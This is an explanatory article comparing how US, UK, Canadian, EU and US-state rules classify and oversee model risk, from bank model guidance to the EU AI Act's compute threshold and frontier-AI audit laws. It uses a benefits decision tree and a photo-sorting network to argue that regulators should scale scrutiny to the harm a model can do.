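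The guidance is not binding. Supervisors will not criticize a bank just for not following it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

### What the guidance leaves out

SR 26-2 defines a model as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. The 2011 definition did not include the word "complex". The new definition excludes simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet calculation, and fixed rules not based on such theories. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving".

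Under the guidance, whether a set of rules counts as a model depends on where the rules came from. Suppose two lenders use the same ten-leaf decision tree. One lender trained it on past loans with a statistical program, so it is presumably a model, if ten leaves are enough to be "complex". At the other lender, managers wrote the same ten rules in a meeting, so the guidance doesn't apply, even though both lenders refuse the same people. If anything, the second tree needs more checking, because nobody had to compare it with data.

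In the UK, by contrast, a bank should consider applying the relevant parts of the PRA's principles to a set of fixed rules, even though the rules are not a model, if they are complex and have a material bearing on business decisions. The PRA's examples include electronic trading systems and systems for detecting money laundering. A ten-leaf tree would probably be too simple to qualify.

Among more complex models, SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic ones, such as a chatbot that advises customers or an agent that moves money. The footnote leaves the choice of controls for these to the bank's general risk management. A neural network that produces credit scores is still covered because it is neither generative nor agentic. A language model that reads an application and writes "refuse" does much the same job, but on a literal reading SR 26-2 doesn't cover it.

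The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says the agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. The bulletin also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

In November, the OCC issued a framework to help its examiners evaluate these newer systems. It announced the framework in *Super Intelligence* (2026), whose title is a recent executive order's name for artificial intelligence. In the framework, the OCC (2026) suggests classifying risk by the potential consequences, how much agency the bank gives the system and how closely people oversee it, "rather than the technical sophistication" of the technology. It says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions, for example, could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write internal drafts.

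The OCC's framework gives examiners questions to ask, but it doesn't establish supervisory expectations for banks, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Questions about AI had already become part of routine bank examinations, according to a June Reuters report relayed in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026).

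State agencies supervise about 79 percent of US banks. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the agencies' umbrella group has published questions and risk tiers for examiners. In *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, Pape (2026) reports that a group of state attorneys general wants Congress to reverse the federal agencies' approach of leaving agentic AI outside their guidance.

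### Canada's risk rating

Canada's financial regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), chose a much broader scope. Its *Guideline E-23*, which takes effect on 1 May 2027, applies to insurers as well as banks. It replaces a 2017 guideline for deposit-taking institutions (Austin and Ariganello, 2026, *Client Advisory*).

OSFI's definition of a model includes machine learning and methods based on human judgment, and makes no exception for generative AI or agents. Some commenters wanted a narrower definition, but OSFI replied that it had deliberately left it broad. The decision tree that the managers wrote in a meeting could therefore count as a model in Canada.

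Each model gets a risk rating based on factors that include the size of the portfolio, the model's purpose, its effect on customers, the reliability of its data, and its "complexity or level of autonomy". Including autonomy is useful because it distinguishes a model that advises a loan officer from an identical one that automatically sends refusal letters.

A model's risk rating determines how thoroughly and how often the institution reviews and monitors the model, how much the institution documents, and how senior the approver must be. Institutions can exempt models with negligible risk from most of these requirements, as long as they approve and track the exemptions. The rating describes the risk before any controls, so an institution can't lower the rating by promising to monitor the model closely.

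OSFI says that after a review, an institution may have to restrict how it uses a model, add safeguards or even try "a different modeling approach". The last option is closer than anything in the British or American text to Rudin's proposal that companies should use interpretable models for important decisions, but OSFI gives it only as an example.

### Sorting by use and by computing power

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, first classifies systems by their use. It bans a few practices and lists high-risk uses, including hiring, judging creditworthiness and deciding eligibility for public benefits. Companies that supply systems for these uses must manage risks, check the quality of training data, keep technical documentation and logs, make human oversight possible, and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness. These duties are the same whether the system uses a decision tree or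 a neural network.

The technique used to build a system still affects whether the Act applies at all. The Act covers only systems that infer from their inputs how to produce an output, and its introductory text says this shouldn't include rules written entirely by people. A decision tree trained on past benefit decisions would count, but one written by officials probably would not. The US guidance for banks makes almost the same distinction.

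Under the original text of the EU AI Act, most of the high-risk duties applied from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as lending and benefits, so companies need to check the current text for their start date.

Sorting by use doesn't work for a model that people can use for almost anything, so the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. It presumes that such a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text. A model with 100 billion weights would therefore cross the line after about 17 trillion tokens:

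6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²⁵.

The threshold measures the computation used to train a model rather than the model's size, so even a model with 10 billion weights would cross it after training on 170 trillion tokens. Training computation is a rough guide to what a model can do, and a developer can estimate it before training begins.

Developers of models above the threshold must evaluate them (including by adversarial testing), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. Developers can argue that their model doesn't pose systemic risks despite exceeding the threshold. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later.

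### Audits in state law

Several US states are turning to outside auditors for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* describes laws enacted in 2026. The Coalition is an advocacy group that helped shape some of them, so it is not neutral about how well they will work.

| State | Law | What it does |
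|---|---|---|
| Illinois | SB 315 | requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, with rules on access and on publishing the results |
| California | SB 813 and AB 1405 | has a state agency convene groups to write standards for auditors, sets up a register and bans unregistered auditors |
| Virginia | HB 797 | has a state commission study how to license auditors and recommend legislation |

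Only the Illinois law requires developers to be audited. They must also publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and update it every year.

Financial auditors can check a company's accounts against detailed standards. The Coalition compares the new AI auditors to accounting firms, but the main US framework for AI, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is voluntary, and California's groups still have to write their standards. Until better standards exist, an audit may be able to confirm that a developer followed its own safety plan, but not that the plan is good enough.

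### A benefits tree and a photo sorter

Suppose a ten-leaf decision tree determines which of a million people receive benefits, and a large neural network sorts holiday photos. Suppose also that all five schemes applied to both models, even though neither belongs to a bank.

| Scheme | Benefits tree | Photo network |
|---|---|---|
| UK | high materiality, low complexity | low materiality, high complexity |
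| US bank guidance | rigorous oversight if trained on data; outside if officials wrote it | mostly just monitoring |
| Canada | probably a high rating | possibly exempt |
| EU | high-risk if trained on data; probably outside if officials wrote it | no high-risk duties |
| Illinois | no audit | no audit |

The UK result depends on how a bank combines its materiality and complexity ratings, which the PRA doesn't specify. If a bank scored each from 1 to 3, the tree would get 3 for materiality and 1 for complexity, and the network would get 1 and 3. Adding the scores gives both models 4 and multiplying them gives both 3, so either method would put the two in the same tier. A bank that looked at materiality first would put the tree well above the network.

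The decision tree needs closer scrutiny than the photo-sorting network because its errors can do more harm. If one of the tree's leaves is wrong and 2 percent of applicants reach it, 20,000 people lose money they may need for food or rent. A network that misfiles 5 percent of photos makes people spend longer looking for their pictures.

The US and EU schemes rank the decision tree first if someone trained it on data, but may not cover it if officials wrote it. Only Canada's scheme, of the five, would probably rank it first in both cases.

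### Is complexity a good measure of risk?

The PRA's argument that complex models are more uncertain has a lot of support. If a large network and the ten-leaf tree both decided benefits, auditors would have to do far more work on the network to reach the same confidence, and its high capacity would leave more room for undetected changes after the audit.

Regulators may have to use some measure of scale to classify general-purpose models. They can't classify a new language model by its use, because millions of people will find uses that its developer never considered. If regulators waited to see those uses, they would start their scrutiny only after the harm had happened.

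Complexity is a very weak indicator of how much damage a fault would do. It also has no single scale, since the number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify, and a deep tree can have very high capacity. A bank that rated complexity by model type or number of weights would therefore get some models wrong.

The EU's computing threshold has a different weakness. It will become less accurate as developers learn to get the same abilities from less training, because models below the line will be able to do what only models above it could do before. An agent's abilities also depend on its tools and on how long it may work on a task, neither of which affects the amount of computation used in training.

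Tiers can also give banks a reason to make models look simpler than they are. For example, a bank could divide one complicated model into ten small ones, each in a low tier. Reviewing them separately would miss problems that arise from the combination, just as a hundred easily read decision trees can form an ensemble that is very hard to check. SR 26-2 advises banks to assess how their models interact, but a bank faces no criticism for ignoring this advice.

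Regulators would do better to base the confidence they require on the possible harm, and to use complexity to estimate how much work reaching that confidence will take. They would then not exempt the benefits tree just because it is simple. A computer can check all ten leaves in well under a second, and an official could read them in a few minutes, so an exemption would save almost no work.
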